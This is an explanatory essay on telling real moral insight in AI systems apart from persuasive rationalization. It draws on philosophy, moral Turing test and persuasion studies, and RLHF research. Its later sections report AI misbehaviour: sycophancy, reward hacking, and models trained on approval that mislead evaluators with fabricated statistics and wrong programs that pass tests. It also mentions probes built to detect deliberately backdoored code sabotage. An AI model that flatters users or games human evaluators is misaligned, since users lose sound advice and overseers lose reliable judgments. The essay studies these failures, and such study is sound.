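# Persuasive moral rationalization mistaken for superior moral insight

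## What separates moral insight from a convincing rationalization

People now ask conversational AI systems for moral advice and get arguments in reply. These systems might one day reason about ethics better than people do. They might also only become more persuasive, while their moral judgment stays the same or gets worse, and readers might mistake the added persuasiveness for better judgment. That risk involves both an old problem in philosophy, how to tell a teacher from a flatterer, and a recent one in machine learning, how training a system on people's approval affects it.

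Suppose a member of a hospital's research committee has to vote on a study that will test a new heart valve in pigs. She asks an AI system whether the study is morally acceptable, expecting an answer about pain relief and the number of animals. Instead, the system argues that anyone who puts a creature at risk for the benefit of others owes that creature something, just as armies accept that they owe something to wounded soldiers. Killing the surviving pigs after the data are collected would break that obligation, it concludes, so the hospital may run the study only if it keeps the survivors in comfort until they die of old age. She has never considered this argument. She reads it twice, looks for a flaw, finds none, and votes for the study on the condition that the hospital cares for the surviving pigs in this way.

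### Three histories of one text

Different processes could have produced the same few hundred words. The system may have reached its conclusion by working through what risk and benefit imply, in which case it would have written something else if the facts about pigs or debts had been different.

The system may have produced the text because text like it convinces people. Perhaps, over many rounds of training, people preferred answers with a fresh analogy and a confident tone, and training made such answers more common. If so, the system would have argued just as tidily for the opposite conclusion if that had convinced readers equally well.

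Alternatively, the text may exist because it pleases this reader. Earlier in the conversation, she said she would like to approve the study but hates the thought of the killing. The retirement clause lets her approve it without having to think about the killing.

A real answer is probably some mixture, and she can't tell the proportions from the wording. The definitions therefore have to refer to more than the wording. A *moral insight* is a moral conclusion that a person or system reaches because the considerations support it, through a process that would have reached another conclusion had they differed. *Moral rationalization* is producing reasons to defend a moral verdict that those reasons did not determine. *Sophistry* is argument that convinces for reasons unrelated to its soundness, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. A moral claim has *moral novelty* if most people today reject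 it or have not considered it, which is a much easier standard to meet. The retirement clause may well be novel under all three histories.

In *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016) describe Dana, who gets a $20 bill in change from a newspaper seller instead of a $1 bill. She keeps it, reasoning that a man who can't count change shouldn't be selling papers, that last week's paper was wet, and that everybody does it. If she had seen someone else keep the money, she would have thought it plainly wrong. Schwitzgebel and Ellis offer two tests for rationalization. The first asks whether the person would have held the same conclusion without those reasons, either for other reasons or for none. The second asks whether the same reasons would have seemed good enough if the person hadn't preferred that conclusion.

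They treat these as symptoms of rationalization rather than as its definition, partly because even a habitual rationalizer sometimes lands on good reasons. If the system turned out to have rationalized, its support for the clause would be no evidence for the clause, and the committee member would have to start again from the argument itself. But the clause could still be right, so it would not follow that the hospital may kill the surviving pigs.

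It is also not a fault, on their account, to start with a conclusion and then look for reasons. Someone who reads a study by ice cream manufacturers claiming that ice cream adds three years to life may reasonably look for the flaw. The problem arises when a factor with no bearing on the truth guides the search and doesn't appear among the stated reasons.

### The cook, the doctor and the question of intent

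Plato's *Gorgias* (English text on Perseus) contains the classic version of the complaint. Gorgias, a teacher of rhetoric, agrees with Socrates that some persuasion gives the hearer knowledge and some gives only belief, and that courtroom speeches about right and wrong give only belief. He also boasts that an orator would beat a doctor if the two competed before the Assembly for the post of physician.

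Socrates uses the boast as a charge against rhetoric. Later in the Perseus text, he says that if a cook and a doctor argued before a jury of boys about which foods are healthy, the doctor would starve to death. He calls cookery a kind of flattery because it "aims at the pleasant and ignores the best", and he puts rhetoric and sophistry in the same category.

Gorgias has a better point than Socrates allows. He describes visiting sick people with his brother and other doctors, and persuading them to accept medicine or surgery when the doctors could not. Persuasive skill can lead people to a true conclusion, but the objection remains that it works just as well for a false one.

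Socrates also suggests detecting a flatterer by asking for an account of causes, which the cook cannot give because he has only a knack. This test is much weaker against a language model, which can produce an account of anything at any length. Asking it for reasons mostly produces more text of the kind already in doubt.

People can mistake rationalization for insight without anyone intending to deceive them, although Socrates talks as if flattery were a swindle. Schwitzgebel and Ellis exclude deliberate lies from rationalization and stress that the bias can operate outside the thinker's awareness. They cite an experiment by Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner (2002) in which participants assessed college applicants and then ranked the criteria for admission. Participants who scored high on a measure of prejudice tended to rank test scores above school grades when the Black applicant had poor test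 scores, and school grades above test scores when he had poor grades. Most of them would presumably have denied being prejudiced. Their criteria varied to support the same verdict, but a participant could have sincerely believed in the ranking they gave.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) coined the term "U-Sophistry" for sophistry in AI systems that their developers did not intend, the "U" standing for "unintended". The researchers applied an ordinary training method to small models on reading comprehension and programming tasks. After the training, people who had a few minutes to judge each answer approved more of the wrong ones. This kind of sophistry can arise whether or not a language model is capable of intending anything.

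### Training on approval

Language models were ordinarily trained with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). A model first learns to predict text, so when given a question it may continue the text instead of answering. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three further steps. Developers train the model to answer questions. They collect human preferences, typically by showing people two answers to a question and asking which is better. Then they adjust the model to produce the kind of answers people prefer. The method suits goals that people cannot write down. Good moral advice is surely one of these, since few people could state a formula for it, but most will say which of two answers they like more.

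People are too slow and too expensive to rate every answer during training, so developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the ratings, and they use its predictions as the score. It gives each answer a number r, and developers fit it so that the gap between two numbers matches the odds of a human choice:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the person prefers A, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The formula does not include whether A is right. Wen and colleagues distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a hurried human rates it correct, and what the reward model predicts. This kind of training directly optimizes only for the reward model's prediction, so an answer gets the same credit whether it wins people over by being right or by sounding right.

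*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure becomes a worse guide to what it measures once people optimize for it. Teaching to the test is an everyday example. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a model's score and its real quality rise together early in training, but the model later drifts into unusual outputs whose scores depend mostly on superficial correlates of quality. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples. Here the model does improve at what the developers score, but that differs somewhat from what they wanted.

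*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of this. A model can give three answers. Two are common (49% each), with true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third is rare (2%) and worse, at 0.4, but it has a feature that raters like for no good reason. The reward r is 60% true acceptability and 40% that feature. Training multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(r/λ) and rescales, so a smaller λ pushes the model harder toward high-reward answers.

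Suppose the rare answer has the feature in full and the common ones lack it. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. With λ at 0.1, the average acceptability of the model's output rises from 0.74 to 0.82, because most of the probability that shifts goes from the mediocre common answer to the good one. With λ at 0.02, the rare answer makes up 86% of the output and the average falls to 0.47. Someone who checked only under the weaker training pressure, at λ = 0.1, would correctly report an improvement but miss this decline.

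Developers know this, and they usually penalize the model for straying too far from the one they started with. Lambert thinks such measures can limit the problem but that RLHF can never fully solve it, because a learned score is always a stand-in. For mathematics and code, developers now widely use a partial solution, which is to reward answers that a program can verify.

Carlsmith points out in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that ethics never gets the kind of empirical feedback that eventually settles a forecast. We can observe where moral opinion converges, but that doesn't tell us whether the consensus is right. Moral arguments are therefore mostly evaluated by judges who can be swayed by how persuasive an argument sounds, even when it is wrong.

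*Sycophancy* is fitting an answer to what the user believes or wants to hear. An argument that convinces most people exploits weaknesses they share, while a sycophantic one only has to match the wishes of one reader, who has often just typed them in. Lambert gives the example of a user who told OpenAI's GPT-4o, after an update in April 2025, that they felt like both a god and a prophet. The model replied with admiration. According to Lambert, preference data can reinforce such behavior if it gives too much weight to supportiveness or confidence and too little to accuracy. For the committee member, the equivalent is a reply that gives her a principled reason to vote the way she already wanted to.

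### "Sound" with moral facts and without them

All of this assumes that a moral argument can convince people and still be unsound, but some readers will doubt that ethics has any standard such an argument could fail to meet.

If there are moral facts, as moral realists hold, the distinction is simple. An argument is sound if its premises, including the moral ones, are true and its conclusion follows from them. Whether imposing risk on an animal creates a debt to it is then a matter of fact, so the committee member may be convinced that it does and be wrong.

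If there are no objective moral facts, the natural test is what people would endorse on reflection, by their own standards. Carlsmith, who stays neutral on whether ethics has objective answers, gives the example of medical experiments on pigs. He writes that there may be no single correct way to extend our existing moral practice to that case, but we may still care that the extension proceeds by a method that is in some sense ours. Philosophers usually describe that method as a search for *reflective equilibrium*, in which one adjusts principles to fit intuitions about cases, and intuitions to fit principles, until they agree. The philosopher R. M. Hare similarly asked what I would prefer "after full exposure to logic and the facts", in the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*.

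A person can be convinced by a moral argument even if its conclusion is false or they would reject it on reflection. The committee member might change her mind if she noticed that soldiers serve under an agreement and pigs do not, or if she learned that the same system had given a colleague who wanted to vote no an equally graceful argument for voting no. Carlsmith worries about an AI system that can predict which presentation of a question will get answer A from a person and which will get answer B. If agreement depends on the presentation like that, it is weak evidence of what the person would endorse on reflection, which should concern anti-realists as much as realists.

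The anti-realist standard has a weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that there may be no determinate answer to what someone would want if indefinitely informed, and Carlsmith grants that different people may reach different conclusions through reflection. In some cases, then, there will be no fact about whether an argument was sound, and the retirement clause could easily be one of them. But this helps the sophist less than it might seem to, because an argument that relies on a false factual premise, or on a word like "debt" that changes meaning between two steps, ought to fail however a person reflects on it.

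The claim that an AI system thinks about ethics better than people do is much stronger than the claim that one of its arguments is sound. Hare pictured the ideal moral thinker as an "archangel" with "superhuman powers of thought, superhuman knowledge, and no human weaknesses" (quoted in the reference page *Philosophers*). The archangel can take in any new situation at once and frame a principle he would accept whatever role he had in it. To be better than us at moral thinking, an AI system would have to be closer to this ideal than we are. It would have to know more, reason better and favor nobody, including the person asking.

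Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced systems to become capable of good moral philosophy more or less by default. His main concern is disposition, or whether a system will use that ability. A system could in principle know what its readers would endorse on reflection and still write what they applaud. The committee member's conviction is evidence of superior moral thinking only to the extent that a less informed or more biased source would have been less likely to convince her.

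## How AI moral answers win high ratings and change minds

Much of the evidence that AI reasons about ethics better than people comes from experiments in which people rated moral answers without knowing who had written them. Other experiments measured whether people changed their views after talking to a chatbot. AI has done well on both measures, but neither directly measures whether its arguments were sound.

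### The modified Moral Turing Test

In Alan Turing's original test, a computer passes if a judge can't tell its answers from a person's. Allen and colleagues proposed a moral version in 2000, but noticed that a computer could fail it by giving answers that were recognizably better than a person's. So they also suggested a comparative test, which the computer passes if judges consider its answers at least as moral as the human ones.

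*Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) compared moral explanations written by people with ones from OpenAI's model GPT-4. The study used ten short scenarios. In five, someone does something seriously wrong, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint or shooting a dog. In the other five, someone breaks a convention, for example by wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers asked 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course to explain in a few sentences why each act was or wasn't wrong, and trained raters picked the best answers. The researchers asked GPT-4 the same question and kept its first reply.

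A sample of US adults, representative by age, gender and ethnicity, then read the ten pairs side by side. (The abstract gives 299 people, while the analysis covers 286.) Nobody told them that a computer had written half of the answers, and only seven guessed it. For each pair, they answered ten questions, such as which answer they agreed with more and which author was more virtuous, and could choose neither.

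A participant who chose GPT-4 in all ten pairs on a question would give it a lead of 10. Its average lead was 2.96 for intelligence, 2.40 for rationality, 2.10 for agreement and 1.54 for trustworthiness. It led by a little over 1 on virtue, fairness and being the better person. The answers did not differ significantly in how compassionate, emotional or biased they seemed.

Aharoni and colleagues call the overall effect large, and it was consistent across participants, but GPT-4's leads are modest. Someone who agreed with GPT-4 in six pairs and with the student in four would give GPT-4 a lead of 2.

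On the robbery, the student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent, hard-working man to feed his addiction. GPT-4 answered that the robber had violated the passer-by's right to safety and personal autonomy, and that spending the money on drugs would perpetuate a cycle of addiction and harm. GPT-4's answer is tidier and doesn't make up details about the victim, but both answers condemn the robbery, as practically everyone would. On the five serious wrongs, then, participants were mostly comparing explanations of the same uncontroversial verdict. Explaining why robbery is wrong better than a first-year student does takes skill, but it is very different from reaching a correct moral conclusion that other people have missed.

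When the researchers told participants that a computer had written one answer in each pair, 80% of them identified the computer's answer more than half the time. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the original one. Although participants had just preferred a computer's answers, they thought it rather unlikely that a computer could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence.

### A professional columnist as the opponent

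Kwame Anthony Appiah, a professor of philosophy and law at New York University, is much stronger competition than undergraduates. He writes The Ethicist, an advice column in the *New York Times*, and two research groups have compared his advice with a model's.

In a study by Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025), 501 US adults rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo as more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than those of other participants, though the differences were small, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. In a second study, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from Appiah's column and from GPT-4o. They rated GPT-4o higher on almost every measure, but saw no significant difference in nuance. GPT-4o's advice contained more moral and more positive language, which could explain part of the result. According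 to Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks readers should treat such results skeptically because the column's questions are so hard.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) also point out, in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, that GPT-4o's training data overlapped in time with at least some of the columns, so it may have included Appiah's answers. In their own study, they avoided this problem by giving GPT-4 twenty dilemmas that the newspaper published after the model's release. They also gave it one sample of Appiah's writing to imitate, so that a difference in style would not decide the outcome.

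The raters were 17 academics and members of the clergy, 69 MBA students and 100 people recruited online. Participants who rated single pieces of advice on a seven-point scale found the two sources about equally useful. Participants who saw both side by side chose GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. Most of that preference came from the online group, which chose GPT-4's advice 59.6% of the time. The MBA students chose it 51.3% of the time and the experts 55.5%, and neither figure differs reliably from 50%.

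The expert result is weak evidence that experts consider GPT-4's advice equal to Appiah's. Only eleven experts made these choices, and the estimate is compatible with them preferring GPT-4 anywhere from about a third to three quarters of the time.

In a larger experiment with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues varied what participants knew. People who saw only the dilemmas said they would rather ask an AI system than a human expert in 27% of cases. People who read advice from both chose the AI's in 47% of cases when the sources were labeled and 54% when they were not. Part of the increase from 27% to 47% may come from a difference in the questions, since the first group said whom they would rather ask and the others said which text was more useful. The difference between 47% and 54% is easier to attribute to the labels, because those two groups read identical advice.

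Readers therefore mark an argument down when they know that an AI system wrote it. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) similarly found in *A moral Turing test* that participants agreed less with answers they believed to be AI-generated, whoever had written them. This distrust is only a weak safeguard against people believing whatever a chatbot tells them, because it lowers the ratings of good arguments as well as bad ones.

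### How much of the preference is style?

In November 2025, *Scientific Reports* published a reply to the study by Aharoni and colleagues, which had appeared in the same journal. The reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the participants' preference to the language of GPT-4's answers.

That is plausible, because GPT-4's answers were still about a quarter longer than the students' after the researchers had told it to be brief. When participants were asked afterwards how the two sets of answers differed, 70% mentioned length and 70% mentioned word choice.

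Still, style does not explain all of the results. GPT-4 presumably wrote about T-shirts at funerals in much the same style as about armed robbery, yet participants preferred its answers more strongly on serious wrongs, where its median lead was 0.90 over five pairs, than on breaches of convention, where it was 0.40. Perhaps a formal tone suits a grave subject better. If not, something in the content must also have mattered.

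Garcia and colleagues collected answers to 60 scenarios from people and from two models of the GPT-3.5 family, then asked 153 new participants to judge whether a person or an AI had written each answer and whether they agreed with it. Participants preferred the human answers on non-moral questions and the AI answers on dilemmas where the person deciding must do the harm directly, such as pushing someone off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would kill five. The preference for AI answers on these dilemmas was not statistically significant for the older model. Length, typos and first-person pronouns predicted whether participants thought a person or an AI had written an answer, but did not by themselves predict agreement. This counts against the simplest version of the style explanation, in which people reward longer and cleaner text.

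The columnist experiment by Meincke and colleagues also doesn't settle whether people value AI advice for its substance or its delivery. GPT-4 did comparably well while imitating Appiah, so it didn't need its usual style, but it was still borrowing the style of an accomplished professional writer. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that their participants judged substance and delivery together. They also report that in four of the twenty dilemmas, people were less inclined to choose the AI after reading its advice, which hints that substance matters. These were lighter questions, such as whether one may move unattended beach gear, and Appiah had told the reader plainly what to do while GPT-4's advice was abstract.

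Style and reasons are hard to separate, partly because they overlap. "Personal autonomy" is a choice of words, but it also names a moral consideration that the student's answer left out, so removing it to equalize the style would remove part of the argument. A better experiment would rewrite the student's reasons in GPT-4's style and GPT-4's reasons in the student's, then test whether the ratings followed the style or the reasons. If they clearly followed the style, that would show that the ratings hadn't depended on the reasons, but not whether GPT-4's reasons were better.

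All of these ratings are of old models. The papers by Meincke and by Garcia appeared in 2026 but report tests of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and of older systems. Newer models write better and may well reason better, but it would be hard to tell from ratings like these which of the two had improved.

### One model with two moral outlooks

A rating shows what someone thinks of an argument, but not whether it changed their mind. For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from GPT-4o. They programmed one to judge an act by the total well-being it produces (utilitarianism) and the other to rule out certain acts even when they would lead to a better outcome (deontology).

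To measure the effect on people, they used twenty dilemmas that each ask whether some harmful act is acceptable. In ten of them the harm prevents something worse, so the two outlooks disagree. In the other ten it doesn't, and both outlooks reject it. The method, called *process dissociation*, assumes that a person rejects a harmful act because of its overall consequences with probability U. When consequences don't lead the person to reject it, they reject it because harm is off limits with probability D. This gives two equations:

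share of harms rejected when both outlooks object = U + (1 − U) × D

share of harms rejected when only the rule objects = (1 − U) × D

U is the share of harms a person rejects when both outlooks object, minus the share they reject when only the rule objects. D is that second share divided by 1 − U. Someone who rejects nine of ten harms of the first kind and five of ten of the second has a U of 0.4 and a D of about 0.83. D can't be calculated for a person who gives the utilitarian answer every time, because U is then 1 and the formula divides by zero. Lyu and colleagues excluded five such people across their two experiments.

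In the first experiment, 124 participants judged the dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots and judged it again. Two weeks after that they judged them all again alone. Each chatbot raised the inclination that matched its own principles and left the other roughly unchanged. Directly after the conversations, the deontological chatbot's group scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on D than the other group, and the utilitarian chatbot's group scored 0.98 higher on U. Two weeks later the gaps had narrowed to 0.53 and 0.73.

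Lyu and colleagues conclude that participants had internalized the arguments. They may be right, but the final round used the same twenty dilemmas, so a participant who remembered their earlier answers would look just as persuaded. The researchers consider two weeks long enough to limit this, though people may well remember a dilemma they have debated at length.

The second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a control group that talked to no chatbot, and the effects were of similar size. It also asked participants about eleven proposed policies that neither chatbot had tried to persuade them about, including legal euthanasia, mandatory vaccination, restrictions on gun ownership and harsher interrogation of terrorists. According to the analysis, the deontological chatbot raised participants' deontological inclination, which lowered their willingness to vote for each of the eleven. Lyu and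 colleagues suggest that people who worry about doing wrong themselves become reluctant to endorse any change. The utilitarian chatbot had no comparable effect. These estimates are indirect because they combine the chatbot's effect on deontological inclination with the link between that inclination and people's votes, so they are weaker evidence than a direct difference in votes between groups would be.

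The researchers fixed each chatbot's principles before the first conversation. A chatbot told to defend the rule would defend it whatever the considerations were, so its arguments were moral rationalizations by design, and they persuaded people. On the ten dilemmas where the outlooks disagree, one chatbot made people more willing to reject the harm and the other made them less willing. Both groups can hardly have gained moral insight, unless each chatbot happened to move just those people who, on reflection, would have wanted to move in its direction.

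*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reports that ChatGPT gave conflicting moral advice without special programming, and that this advice still influenced users' judgment.

### Out-persuading champion debaters

The largest experiments concern politics. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analyzed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main studies, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on UK policy, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system for about 15 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group discussed a non-political topic. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which are far newer than those in the rating studies.

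| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with control (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them were coached by practicing against the AI system that had beaten them and reading what it would have written in their place. No individual persuader's estimated effect exceeded the AI average. In a separate study, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control chat, canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person and Claude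 Opus 4.6 raised 21.3 pence more.

The AI systems seem to have won largely by writing more. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Hackenburg and others had already found, in a 2025 *Science* paper, that the number of such claims predicts persuasion, and the new experiments used the fact-heavy instructions that had worked best in that study.

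Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, which suggests that false claims also persuaded people. Listeners mostly couldn't tell when claims were false, as the share of false claims had a correlation of just 0.05 with their sense that the other party had lied or made things up. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

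These are correlations, and Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why more claims persuade. Each claim may add a little weight, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a listener cares about. Listeners may instead treat the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. That would be sophistry as defined earlier, because the length of a list has nothing to do with whether it supports the conclusion.

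The AI advantage might be smaller in an argument about what a hospital owes its pigs than in one about UK policy, because there are fewer facts to cite. But the two chatbots in Lyu and colleagues' study shifted people's judgments on invented dilemmas, where the facts are stipulated, so moral persuasion evidently doesn't depend on citing many statistics.

Most of the political effect had faded five to ten months later. Among the people who answered again, the AI effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants talked to a chatbot for only a quarter of an hour, so these experiments don't show how the effects of daily conversations add up.

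### What approval is worth as evidence

A reader's approval can still be evidence that an argument is sound. How strong it is depends on how much more often readers approve of sound arguments than of unsound ones:

odds of soundness after approval = odds before × (approval rate for sound arguments ÷ approval rate for unsound arguments)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an argument has a 50% chance of being sound and that readers approve of 80% of sound arguments. If they also approve of 40% of unsound ones, their approval raises the chance that the argument is sound to 67%. If they approve of 75% of unsound ones, their approval raises it to only 52%.

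The rating experiments with GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not measure how readers rate unsound arguments. The researchers compared a model's answers with a person's and did not include arguments they knew to be bad. A high rating in such an experiment shows that readers found nothing that put them off. If the readers are attentive and the argument is simple, that rules out the cruder mistakes, but it shows much less about a subtle argument. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues ask whether 13 models reason or merely sound as if they do, and readers' approval cannot settle that question.

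Hackenburg and colleagues come closest to providing the missing ratio. They found, discouragingly, that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, so the ratio may be close to one for factual claims. An automated fact-checker could look up those claims, but no search will establish whether putting an animal at risk creates a debt to it.

People who ask about their own lives may be worse judges than the participants in these experiments, most of whom had no stake in the answer and so were harder to flatter.

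Ratings can also undervalue real moral insight. Aharoni and colleagues asked participants ten questions, including which answer they agreed with more. GPT-4 did well on that question partly because it defended verdicts that most people already share. A system that correctly defended a view most people reject would tend to score worse on it, and perhaps on trustworthiness and virtue too. Even if the hospital's duty to its surviving pigs is a real moral insight, a representative sample of adults might well have preferred the undergraduate's answer.

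## How training for approval selects convincing moral arguments

When developers train a system on approval, the arguments that readers approve of become more common, whether or not they are sound. A small mathematical model shows how the amount of harm depends on a few quantities.

### Picking the most appealing of a hundred arguments

Suppose a system drafts n arguments about the hospital's pigs, and training keeps the one that appeals most to readers. Let q be how sound a draft is, and let r be its *rhetorical pull*, meaning everything else that makes readers like it. A confident tone adds to r, and so does sycophancy, which here means agreeing with what a particular reader hoped to hear. A draft's appeal is q + r. Both q and r average zero, so a draft with a q of 1 is one unit sounder than the system's typical draft, which may itself be good or bad.

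If q and r are jointly normal (the bell curve, extended to two quantities), the winning draft's soundness is on average

expected q of the winner = Cov(q, q + r) ÷ SD(q + r) × M

Cov is the covariance, which measures how much soundness and appeal vary together. SD is the standard deviation, which measures spread. M is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve, which is about 1.54 for ten drafts and 2.51 for a hundred.

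The winning draft's appeal is on average M standard deviations, or M × SD(q + r), above that of a typical draft. Each extra unit of appeal comes with an average of Cov(q, q + r) ÷ SD(q + r)² extra units of soundness, which is the slope of the line that best predicts soundness from appeal. The formula multiplies these two quantities, and the table applies it to a hundred drafts.

| Case | SD of q | SD of r | Correlation of q and r | Winner's expected q | Winner's expected r |
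|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal spreads | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Pull varies three times as much | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.79 | 7.14 |
| The same, but sounder drafts have less pull | 1 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.47 | 7.11 |

In the first case, approval works fairly well. Picking the most appealing draft gets 1.77, compared with 2.51 for someone who could directly identify and pick the soundest one.

In the second case, the covariance is still 1, but the standard deviation of appeal is √10, or about 3.16, so the winner's soundness is 2.51 ÷ 3.16 = 0.79. The argument has improved, but 90% of its extra appeal comes from pull, so a reader who mistook the whole gain for better moral reasoning would overestimate the improvement about tenfold.

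In the third case, the winner is less sound than a draft picked at random. This happens whenever the correlation is below −SD(q) ÷ SD(r), which is −1/3 here. In ethics the correlation could plausibly be negative, because someone making a careful moral argument often has to admit what it can't show, which can put readers off. It could also be positive, since being right makes it easier to be clear. The model doesn't determine which is more common.

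Setting the averages to zero only fixes the scale. Adding q and r together is a stronger assumption, because it means that enough charm can make up for any mistake. Real readers may reject an argument outright once they notice a mistake, which would keep the most crudely flawed arguments from winning.

The bell curve matters most because it makes the slope the same everywhere, so more drafts only push soundness further in the same direction. In the third case, the winner's q is −0.29 with ten drafts and −0.61 with a thousand. The model therefore can't reproduce the earlier example with a rare, overrated answer, where mild optimization helped and strong optimization hurt.

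With a different distribution of pull, choosing from more drafts can lower the winner's expected soundness. Suppose all drafts have the same pull except one in a hundred, which contains a trick that readers can't resist and that is unrelated to soundness. Among ten drafts, the trick rarely appears, and the winner's expected soundness is about 1.39. Among 300, it nearly always appears, so the winner usually comes from the few drafts that contain it, and expected soundness drops to about 0.86.

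Unlike a single choice, real training also adjusts the system after each batch of drafts, so the next batch comes from a different distribution. Developers usually limit how far the system may drift. The table's numbers therefore don't predict the results of real training, but they show that a prediction would require knowing how much pull varies compared with soundness and whether the two are correlated.

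### The same selection on real conversations

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), whose work also linked persuasion to the number of factual claims, applied almost exactly this procedure to political arguments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the other person's opinion. At each turn, the system wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the reward model selected the one to send.

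This selection raised the persuasive effect of two open models from Meta's Llama family by 2.32 percentage points and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. It raised the persuasive effect of commercial models by only 0.63 points on average. The researchers suspect that the commercial models write more uniform replies (a smaller spread in the formula), which gives the reward model less variation to select from.

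Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether false claims persuade better than true ones by telling a Llama model to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, but it became no more persuasive. Inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of selection, because the selected replies contained more claims and the added ones were less reliable. Selection can therefore lower quality even if no reader likes the resulting fault, as long as it tends to come with something readers do like.

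The study also compared two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI released about seven months apart. The later version was 3.5 points more persuasive, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI has not disclosed how their training differed, so the differences can't be attributed to training for approval. The gap is still larger than any the researchers produced by deliberately training for persuasion.

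### When readers accept more wrong answers

An argument's soundness depends on more than the accuracy of its individual claims. Wen and colleagues came closer to measuring soundness in their study of unintended sophistry. Their main model, Meta's small Llama-2-7B, answered questions about long stories by picking one of two possible answers and arguing for it. Several people with no time limit had established which answer was right.

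Evaluators had access to the story and three minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. During training, a reward model took their place. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments in this same task and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers.

Training raised human approval by 6.0 points with the task-specific reward and by 9.4 points with the general one, while correctness barely changed. The *false acceptance rate*, the share of unsound arguments that a judge accepts as sound, rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the task-specific reward. Evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after training, so they hadn't become lazy. Their overall error rate reached 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing.

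The false acceptance rate is the number missing from the earlier formula for what approval is worth. Suppose again that readers approve of 80% of sound arguments and that half of all arguments are sound. With the false acceptance rate before training on approval, 41.0%, a reader's approval raises the chance that an argument is sound from 50% to 66%. With the rate after training, 65.1%, approval raises it to only 55%, so approval is much weaker evidence that an argument is sound.

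Before training, the model's wrong answers were often easy to spot. The model would start by defending answer A and end by defending answer B, or quote evidence unrelated to its conclusion. After training, its wrong answers came with consistent arguments and evidence that looked more convincing. In one wrong answer, about the economics of open-access journals, the model invented statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

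In a second task, on programming, training rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. After training, some wrong programs passed every test an evaluator thought of, and the false acceptance rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The moral equivalent would be an argument that answers the objections readers think of first but fails on one that nobody raises.

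Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the problem with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its text. Such a probe had scored 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%, at spotting flawed code from a model whose developers had deliberately trained it to write such code on cue. On Wen's programming model, it did no better than chance. One explanation is that training a model to sabotage code creates an internal state that marks the sabotage, which a model lacks if it came to make plausible mistakes without such training.

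### What the evaluators' answer key was worth

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the reward models were never given the stories and could therefore only score how an argument sounded. The model being trained was given only the opening of each story, which in about 86–88% of cases contained too little information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

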